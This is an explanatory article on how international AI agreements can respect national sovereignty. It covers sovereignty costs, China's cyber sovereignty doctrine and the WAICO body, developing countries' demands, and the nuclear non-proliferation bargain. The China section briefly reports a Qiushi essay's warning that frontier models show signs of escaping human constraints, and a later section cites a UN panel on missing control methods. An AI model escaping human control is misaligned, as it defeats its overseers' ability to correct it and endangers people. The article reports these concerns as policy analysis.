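# International AI agreements designed to respect national sovereignty

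## What does an AI agreement cost a state's sovereignty?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) respects national sovereignty if the states that join it accept common limits but keep the power to write and enforce the rules on their own territory. Such agreements attract interest because many governments accept that advanced AI carries shared dangers but refuse to place their AI industries under an international authority. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response to AI as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". It cites a 2024 United Nations count covering the seven most important international AI initiatives. The wealthy, industrialised members of the G7 belonged to all seven, and a hundred other states belonged to none.

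### What an agreement would regulate

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI, roughly, as information-processing systems that use inferences from data to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Diplomats focus mostly on general-purpose models, each of which can write, program and analyse images. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at any given time.

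Developers train such a model by having computers process an enormous body of text, images and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic steps. AI chips perform huge numbers of these steps at once, and data centres house the chips and provide the power and cooling they need. Because chips and data centres are physical, one state can hope to count them in another. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the rules apply.

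A limit on training compute is an imprecise control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses such a limit as the working rule and points out that it would not freeze progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models that stay under it.

One country's AI can harm another because a trained model is a file that people can copy, steal or publish, and customers abroad can use it over the internet without having the file. The Carnegie Endowment lists dangers including easier access to biological and nuclear weapons, weaker computer security and a higher risk of war between major powers. A government that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to models from other countries. It may also lose those developers, since firms can move to more permissive countries. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide what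 gets built, how quickly and with what safeguards. There is therefore a case for common rules, but it is difficult to decide who should make them.

### Why signing a treaty is itself a sovereign act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the core meaning of sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Inside its borders, the state outranks every other authority, and outsiders may not interfere with how it governs. Freedom from outside interference matters most for international agreements, so sovereignty here means a state's authority to make and enforce decisions in its own territory without being subject to a higher outside authority. A state can have this authority in some matters and lack it in others. For example, members of the European Union decide on their own defence but share control of trade policy with EU institutions.

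A treaty limits how a state may use this authority, but the usual view is that agreeing to one is also an exercise of it, because states bind themselves by consent and only a sovereign can give that consent. A dispute over the Kiel Canal illustrates this. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal, which is in Germany, open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. In March 1921 the canal authorities turned back a steamer carrying munitions to Poland, which was fighting Soviet Russia. Germany argued that a neutral state's right to stop such cargo was part of its sovereignty, and that it could not have signed the right away in advance. The judges ruled against Germany. They accepted that a treaty restricts what a sovereign may do afterwards, but held that the power to make such promises is itself one of a sovereign's powers.

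Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, extends this reasoning to treaties that give authority to an international body. The state agreed to the treaty and can usually take the authority back, as a member of the World Trade Organization can by leaving. The body therefore controls the state only as long as the state lets it, and on this view critics who treat every such treaty as a surrender overstate the loss.

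Hathaway does not think that consent settles every concern about sovereignty. A government may sign an agreement that its successor wants to leave. An international body may stretch its mandate, or a weak state may consent because a strong one leaves it little choice, as at Versailles. It also matters who consents for the state. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate but no vote in the House of Representatives, so it can bring in a policy that would have failed as an ordinary law. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and to prefer agreements they can plausibly leave.

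### Decision, secrecy and position

Political scientists use the term "sovereignty cost" for what a state gives up by joining an agreement. The best-known account is Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). As Hathaway quotes them, these costs range from a different outcome on a single issue, to the loss of authority over a whole area of policy, to deeper encroachments on the state.

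Hathaway finds this too broad, because anything that changes an outcome would then count as a cost to sovereignty. She prefers to count only losses of autonomy, and infers that an agreement which gives no authority to an international body has little or no sovereignty cost. The difference matters for AI. Suppose two rivals agree to cap the size of their training runs and to send their own inspectors into each other's data centres. No international body gains any power, so the narrow definition counts almost no sovereignty cost, but both governments would probably disagree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. The wider definition fits what governments resist, because it counts whatever a state gives up in freedom of decision, secrecy or control over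 its territory by joining. For AI it helps to separate three losses.

Loss of decision occurs when others set the rule or decide when it changes. In an example from Finke's paper, the parties cap training compute and appoint a council of experts to say when it is safe to raise the cap. One government may worry mostly about unemployment while the council worries about AI systems that escape control, or the council may be more cautious than the governments are collectively. Finke expects states to see this as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join.

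A state loses some secrecy when others check its compliance. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how many chips it holds, what they are running and how the model works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that developers often treat a model's internal design as highly sensitive intellectual property. Firms as well as militaries can block an agreement to protect their secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents their argument, monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and for many weapons no level of monitoring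 does both.

Loss of position means that a rival catches up or pulls ahead while the state complies with the agreement. In mid-2026 Finke put the American lead over China at around seven months, which could disappear during a dispute over whether somebody had cheated. Finke also considers the risk that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre on record took about four months, so Finke recommends allowing parties to leave at four months' notice.

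A state that falls behind in AI keeps all its legal authority, but governments still see this as a loss of sovereignty, because a state with much stronger AI might be able to override the decisions of weaker ones. To address this danger, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, so that the models would refuse to help override those countries' decisions. The same danger gives weaker states a reason to sign an agreement. If no state accepts any limits, weaker states may end up with less freedom in practice to make their own decisions than a treaty would have left them.

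Hathaway's point about the power to withdraw applies much better to some of these losses than to others. A state that leaves an agreement almost immediately regains its freedom of decision, but it cannot take back what a rival learned from inspections, and it may never recover a lead it gave up by waiting. This is a reason to expect governments to bargain harder over inspections and timing than over the wording of common principles, even if the principles look like the larger concession on paper.

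### From voluntary principles to a supranational regulator

The size of these losses depends on the kind of arrangement. Lawyers distinguish between hard and soft law. In Abbott and Snidal's sense, law is hard when its obligations are binding and precise and a third party has the authority to interpret and apply them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Soft law is easier to agree on and intrudes less on sovereignty. *International Law* (Ku and Diehl 2009), summarizing Abbott and Snidal's work, notes that hard law makes commitments more credible, because other states have better grounds to believe a promise when breaking it would hurt the state that made it.

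Voluntary principles are the least binding kind of agreement. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. A state can ignore it without breaking any legal duty. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but had not adopted the text as of a March 2024 review by the Carnegie Endowment.

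Treaties that states run among themselves fall in the middle in how much sovereignty a state gives up. Ku and Diehl describe international law of this sort as working "between, rather than above, states". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes such a treaty for AI. Developers who train models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of the model, their information security and their internal governance, and a network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. A much stricter plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips.

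A supranational body would limit sovereignty the most, because its decisions bind states even when they object. The European Union is the nearest existing example, and its AI Act sets legally binding rules with fines for those who break them. No global equivalent exists, only ideas for one. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a superintelligence equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have signed, and the agency had no standard model for those agreements until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An international institution therefore need not be supranational. China, the country best known for its doctrine of cyber sovereignty, formally proposed an international institution for AI in July 2025, according to the law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

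The scale from soft to supranational agreements describes who decides, which is only loosely related to how much a state must change. A supranational regulator could set only labelling rules, while a treaty between two governments, with no staff or headquarters, could stop the largest training runs in the world. Designers of sovereignty-respecting agreements therefore hope to place strict limits on a few things without creating an authority above the state, partly because American leaders have so often refused to delegate power to international bodies.

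### Five devices and four tests

The designs rely on five main devices:

- Rules limited to catastrophic risks bind the parties only on dangers that could cause mass harm across borders, and leave the rest of AI policy to each government.
- National implementation means that each state carries out the common obligation through its own laws, regulators and courts.
- Optional protocols are additions to a treaty that bind only the states that separately join them, often under what Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe as a framework convention, a treaty that starts with loosely specified duties and fills them in later.
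- Reciprocal verification lets the parties check each other on equal terms, without a standing international inspectorate.
- Decentralised enforcement leaves penalties and rewards to the parties themselves, for example through trade or access to chips.

Narrow rules, national implementation and optional protocols all reduce how much decision-making power a state gives up. Reciprocal verification spreads the loss of secrecy between states more than it reduces it, because a state that wants to inspect its rival's data centres has to open its own. No treaty provision directly addresses a state's loss of position relative to its rivals. A government that fears falling behind will want to know whether it could detect cheating by the other side and respond in time.

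One question about any agreement of this kind is which states join, above all whether the United States, China and any other country that could build frontier AI do. Another is how far the agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. More demanding agreements tend to attract fewer members.

Another question is whether the other parties would notice a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a secret project, and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. The last question is what would happen if the other parties did notice. Some proposals would give the parties keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such arrangement will exist, and that the main deterrent to a great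 power breaking its promise would be the damage to its reputation.

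## What does China mean by cyber sovereignty, and what does it rule out?

Cyber sovereignty is the Chinese government's term for a state's right to govern the internet, data and online content inside its borders, just as it governs everything else there. China has also applied the idea to AI. Most of the doctrine's founding texts concern how states should treat each other, and they leave more open than its reputation for ruling out any serious international agreement suggests.

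### From the Five Principles to AI

Much of the vocabulary of cyber sovereignty comes from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They don't forbid treaties or foreign inspectors. Because four of the five are explicitly mutual, they are a stronger objection to one-sided duties than to duties in general.

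China applied this thinking to the internet because it disliked how the internet was run. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, recounts that American diplomats promoted open flows of information and a say for companies and civil society, alongside governments, in how the internet was governed. China was wary of this from the 1990s on. It built the Great Firewall, which censors foreign content, and for years limited its engagement abroad. A 2010 government white paper declared that the internet inside China falls under Chinese sovereignty.

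Xi Jinping turned the claim into a foreign policy programme in a speech to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. Xi said countries have the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development", to regulate the internet in their own way and to take part in its international governance "on an equal footing". He also told countries not to pursue "cyber hegemony", a phrase Chinese officials generally use to criticise the United States.

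The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, extended cyber sovereignty to AI. Under it, those who supply AI abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". Most of the thirteen points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 are practical, but its guiding principles include respect for national sovereignty, alongside safety and controllability. Xi's Global Governance Initiative of September 2025 covers far more than AI. The first of its five principles is sovereign equality, and the initiative describes all countries as "equal participants, decision-makers and beneficiaries in global governance".

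### Four different claims

These texts combine several claims under the word sovereignty, and an AI agreement could satisfy some of them while offending others.

China's oldest claim under cyber sovereignty is the right to control content and data at home. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and many of them must register their systems with the internet regulator. Basu concludes that the Chinese government approaches AI governance as a way to entrench state control instead of protecting individual liberties. He adds that a Chinese company's language model might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever in the world people use it, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise to respect other countries' laws and choices. This claim is the easiest for an agreement on catastrophic risks to accommodate,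 because a limit on training runs does not affect what a chatbot may tell its users about protests.

Equal standing in rule-making is a more demanding condition. Under the 2023 initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In the 2025 Global Governance Initiative, China objects to imposing the "house rules of a few countries" on everyone else. A cap on training compute that applies equally to everyone meets this condition on paper, but a rule that let the current leader keep its strongest models while forbidding others to match them would not. China has not always been so strict about equality. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of five recognised nuclear powers, which the treaty treats differently from all other members.

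Non-interference means that outsiders should not try to change how a country governs itself. The 2023 initiative applies this to AI by opposing its use to manipulate public opinion abroad or to intervene in another country's social system. China would object on the same grounds to a treaty that made human rights a condition of membership. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that American developers train their models to refuse to help override other countries' decisions, which is close to what China asks for here.

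The last claim concerns technology blocs and export controls. In its 2023 initiative, China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This is clearly aimed at American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts an open, development-minded Chinese path with an American one of export controls and small, closed clubs. But China has also used export controls. In 2025 it imposed them on rare earths, metals that manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics, and used the controls as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

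### What the texts would allow

The table compares the doctrine with the five devices used in sovereignty-respecting agreements, and with a supranational body. The Chinese texts rarely mention these devices by name, so several entries are inferences from general principles.

| Device | Position in the Chinese texts | Likely sticking point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules limited to catastrophic risks | Permitted. The 2023 initiative wants AI to remain under human control and favours managing systems by their level of risk. | China also wants development and access to technology on the agenda. |
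| National implementation | Favoured. Each country chooses its own model of regulation. | Other governments would have to trust what Chinese regulators report. |
| Optional protocols | Not mentioned, but compatible, since joining is voluntary. | A protocol among a few advanced states could look like an "exclusive group". |
| Reciprocal verification | Not mentioned. The stress on equality favours it over one-sided checks. | Foreigners would gain access to data centres and the models inside them. |
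| Decentralised enforcement | Trade and technology penalties rejected if one state imposes them alone. No position on suspending one's own duties after a breach. | Chip sales are the most obvious penalty available. |
| Supranational body | Excluded in effect, if it could overrule a state that objects. | China does support an international AI institution within the UN framework. |

Even the last row has an exception in the UN Security Council, which can adopt decisions that bind every UN member and whose authority China accepts. China can veto those decisions, so the Council can bind other countries over their objections but not China. A Chinese government might tolerate a strong AI body if it had a similar veto, although most other countries would then have good reason to call the body unequal.

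China's doctrine conflicts most directly with agreement designs that rely on decentralised enforcement. The penalties that the parties could most easily apply, such as cutting off chips or trade, are what China describes as coercion. A treaty might avoid this problem by specifying the penalties in advance and applying them to all parties alike. China would then have consented to them, and they would no longer be unilateral in the sense that China objects to in the 2023 initiative. It is unclear from the texts whether Chinese leaders would accept that argument.

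### Inspectors on Chinese soil

Inspection is the hardest case because it brings foreign officials into territory over which the state claims supreme authority. The 2023 initiative calls for AI technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but it addresses this demand to developers and doesn't specify who would do the reviewing. Neither the Wuzhen speech nor the two 2025 texts mention inspections of AI facilities.

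Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It tells the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The article does not specifically cover treaty inspectors, but it shows how the government treats foreign access more generally. Foreigners may not demand access, but the state can grant it by agreement and will expect the same in return.

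China has admitted foreign inspectors before. Inspectors have visited Chinese chemical sites hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997. An agreement in force since 1989 allows IAEA inspectors to check some Chinese civilian nuclear facilities. The claim that the doctrine excludes foreign inspectors on principle is hard to reconcile with these decades of inspections.

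These precedents are weaker than they appear. China chooses which nuclear facilities to offer for inspection, and its weapons programme is exempt, as are those of the other recognised nuclear powers. The chemical plants are mostly ordinary industrial sites, and what an inspector learns there is unlikely to shift the balance of power. A data centre that trains frontier AI has the commercial value of a chemical plant and some of the military value of a weapons site, and China has never opened such a facility to a rival.

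By contrast, China refused laboratory audits during the dispute over the origins of Covid-19. Early in 2021 it had let an international team, convened with the World Health Organization, visit Wuhan on negotiated terms. That July the organization proposed a further phase that included audits of laboratories in the area of the first known cases. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, publicly rejected the plan and accused its drafters of arrogance towards science. No treaty gave the World Health Organization a right to enter those laboratories, whereas the chemical inspectors had a treaty right that China had accepted years earlier. This difference suggests that access is far easier to obtain if the parties agree on it before anyone is under suspicion, and that an AI agreement which left inspections to be negotiated case by case would fail in the most important cases.

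### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest effort to put the doctrine into practice is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, including those of Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania.

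The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published by Beijing Daily (北京日报, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. Guo also said that China would keep working to get the organization running, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026). As of early December 2026, WAICO therefore has a signed agreement and a chosen headquarters, Shanghai, but is not yet operating.

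SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the first 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (it counts Russia there), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not India. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders and that observers expect none to join. The United States, which has most of the frontier AI companies, is therefore outside.

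A Council of the members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Training and joint research for developing countries are also a priority. None of these accounts describes a power to inspect members, limit what they build or penalise them.

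How the Council votes is less clear. *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (CCTV News [央视新闻], 2026) says that the agreement covers decision procedures and that members will act on the basis of sovereign equality and consultation, but it does not give the voting rule. An opinion article on the state-run website China Diplomacy (2025), published a year before the signing, claimed that companies would have voting rights. The official accounts of the signed agreement do not repeat this claim, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an organization of governments.

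CCTV News also reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. That description is fair. WAICO requires almost no change in what its members do, and they give up little sovereignty by joining, which probably helped it grow. In May 2026 Basu observed that developing countries had not backed the new institution, but by the end of July, 36 countries besides China had signed. Their signatures are evidence that they want training, technology and a place in the discussion, but little evidence of whether they would accept limits.

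WAICO is also in some tension with China's stated preference for the United Nations. China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system. China presents the two as complementary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, in a speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or end up adopting China-led standards.

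### Growing concern at home

WAICO was designed mainly around development, but Chinese officials and Party writers have also begun to discuss loss of control more openly. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

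An essay in Qiushi shows that the Party leadership considers the subject fit for its officials to read about, though it is not a government decision. It also makes it harder to dismiss the risk as a Western pretext for slowing China down. Policy is moving in a similar direction. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

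Such a law would make national implementation more practical, because it would give Chinese regulators binding rules to which they could add an international limit. It would not make the regulators' findings easier for foreigners to check. Still, a government that fears losing control of AI may come to want information about foreign laboratories too, and under its own doctrine it would be hard to ask for this without offering something similar.

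### A principle or a shield?

On a generous reading, China treats sovereignty as a principle about how states make commitments. It may therefore accept quite demanding duties if it has helped to write them, they apply equally to its rivals, and its own authorities carry them out. The chemical inspections and the treaty clause in the Data Security Law both fit this reading. A narrow safety agreement between China and the United States would suit the doctrine better than a broad one because it would not cover censorship, data or industrial policy.

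A more suspicious reading is that the Chinese government invokes sovereignty whenever scrutiny becomes inconvenient. Its refusal to allow laboratory audits in Wuhan supports this. So does its decision in July 2024 to suspend nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows how easily an unrelated dispute can interrupt discussions about safety. Basu also leans towards this reading, since he sees China's diplomacy as an attempt to make its authoritarian domestic norms the standard abroad. WAICO, which has 38 members and no apparent means of checking any of them, is consistent with it.

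The record fits a mixture of the two. China has admitted inspectors where it had agreed to them in advance and had little to lose, and has resisted them where the stakes were high or the request came during a dispute. Other great powers, including the United States, behave in much the same way. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If that mixture is the right explanation, the doctrine is a poor guide to whether China would let outsiders verify limits on frontier AI. Its decision would probably depend more on what inspectors would learn about its chips and models, and on whether it thought it was ahead or behind. An American offer to open its own data centres on identical terms would be a better test than further study of Chinese speeches, although China might still refuse out of the same concern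 for secrecy that made the Soviet Union resist on-site inspection for so long.

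## What do developing countries want in return for accepting limits?

Developing countries' regional strategies and summit declarations are better evidence of the terms on which they would accept limits than WAICO membership is. Most of these governments want to decide for themselves how to regulate AI, and they want the countries with advanced AI to share it. They have said much less about limits on frontier AI, which hardly any of them could build today.

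### Non-interference as a working rule

The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) routinely practice non-interference. ASEAN's charter commits them to stay out of each other's internal affairs and to decide by consultation and consensus. Any member can therefore block a common rule, so joint policy tends to be close to what the least willing government will accept.

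ASEAN's approach to AI follows this pattern. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security. Adoption is voluntary, and the guide replaces no member's laws (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*). It is a practical guide aimed mainly at organisations that develop or use AI commercially, rather than at governments, and it leaves out military uses (Fong, *From Paper to Practice*, 2024). A 2025 supplement also covers frontier and systemic risks, but it too only makes recommendations (The Phnom Penh Post, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, 2025).

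These states have sometimes accepted binding limits. In 1995 all ten countries then in Southeast Asia signed the Bangkok Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Its members must accept IAEA safeguards, and one member can request a fact-finding mission to another. The treaty also protects their right to use nuclear energy for economic development. None of the ten had nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Still, like China's acceptance of chemical inspectors, the treaty shows that states strongly attached to non-interference can accept inspections on agreed and equal terms.

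### What governments have asked for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mostly about development. It recommends that African governments and companies provide most of the investment, to ensure "sovereign AI capabilities", but it also seeks foreign money and technical help. Its safety chapter concentrates on cyberattacks, disinformation and military uses. The strategy mentions existential risk only when recommending that the African Union's Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates, including those on "planetary and existential risks". It complains that most international meetings on AI take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and that few Africans attend.

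In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared that all countries have the right to develop and use AI and to set their own rules for it. They called for easier access to AI technology and its "critical components", which presumably include chips. Their guidelines do not cover military uses.

The BRICS leaders also urged prudence about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They warned that a few actors could control it and leave everyone else dependent, but did not mention AI escaping human control. A cap on training would reduce the danger they described only if it also stopped the leading countries from locking in their advantage. There is more common ground on misuse, since the leaders supported collective protection against malicious uses of AI.

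The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration places no limit on any developer, and on security it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). It also promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" and takes note of a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources.

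None of these texts shows what developing countries would trade for access, because nobody has yet offered them a specific deal.

### India, the Gulf and the poorest countries

India wants to build AI as well as use it. A national programme gives its researchers and companies access to computing power, and Nolan's report put the boost to India from the summit at $200 billion. India therefore has good reason to oppose any rule that would permanently separate countries with frontier AI from countries without it. It has held out before, refusing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it considers discriminatory, and testing nuclear weapons. It still obtained a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2008.

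The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, but they mainly lack advanced chips and the companies that know how to use them. They may also want protection for what they build. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, recounts that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because their computing capacity supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

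A quota of AI chips would be of little use to the least developed countries. Stauffacher points out that about a third of humanity is still offline, and that donated hardware achieves nothing without electricity, internet connections and engineers. Many of these governments are also in or near debt distress. They need money for basic infrastructure and training long before they would approach a limit on frontier AI.

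### What the United Nations has changed

The best-known evidence that developing countries lack a voice is a count of membership in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. The seven initiatives included the declaration from the Bletchley summit and the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

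The count depends on which initiatives are included. It left out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and two UN General Assembly resolutions, all of which include many of the 118. It measures exclusion from forums started mostly by rich countries, not from every discussion of AI. The number has probably fallen since, because the New Delhi declaration's endorsers include Fiji, Mozambique and Bolivia.

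In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue, both open to the concerns of all member states. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from countries as different as the United States, China, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI are lacking. It also concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A shared assessment like this is useful to governments that distrust American or Chinese claims about risk, but the panel may not prescribe policy and has no power to carry out inspections.

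Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw emerging agreement: AI's promise and its wider implications, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include a limit on frontier development. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) statement. So far, the UN process has included many more countries but has not produced binding limits or guaranteed access.

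### The nuclear bargain

The usual model for trading restraint for access is the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular attention to developing countries. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith.

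Many developing states think they have received less than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised them, and their main complaint concerns export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states, agrees on guidelines for what its members will sell and on what conditions. Developing states argue that such controls violate the duty to share nuclear technology (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT maintains that restricting peaceful uses would upset the treaty's balance of rights and obligations and widen the gap with developed countries. China, itself a member of the suppliers' group, has backed them by sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each of which passed with more support than the last.

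Supplier states reply that the right was never unconditional. The United States says suppliers should withhold help that might contribute to a weapons programme. Suppliers also point to the help they have provided. The United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western states, counts 146 countries that have taken part in IAEA technical cooperation, 35 of them among the least developed.

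Both sides have a case because Article IV does not specify how much sharing is enough. It contains no budget or timetable, and each supplier decides which exports are too risky. The number of participating countries is also a weak measure of delivery, since a country that received a little training counts the same as one that received a cancer clinic.

Despite this disappointment, nearly every state still belongs to the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The treaty's review conference failed for the third time in a row in May 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reported that the cause was disagreement over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. Members probably stay mostly because they don't want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. This casts some doubt on Stauffacher's view that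 no binding AI regime will emerge without a credible offer of access. It doesn't refute him, since Article IV was part of the NPT from the start and nobody knows how many states would have joined without it.

### What an AI version would offer

Stauffacher proposes access commitments alongside a narrow set of binding rules on extreme risks. Countries would get help adapting existing open models to their own languages, laws, farms and clinics. He expects this to deliver most of the benefit of training a frontier model at a fraction of the cost. Neighbouring countries would share regional computing centres, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. Development banks would pay to build and maintain open models for everyone. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its training data and methods as well as the model.

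Stauffacher wants lenders to finance electricity, connections, computing and skills together, and donors to fund developing countries' participation in negotiations. The UN Secretary-General has separately proposed a Global Fund on AI. Stauffacher insists that access be "real, funded, and early" because he thinks a vague promise would repeat the failure of Article IV. A treaty could go further by stating amounts and dates, so that each government could tell whether the others had kept their commitments.

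### Does sharing undo the restraint?

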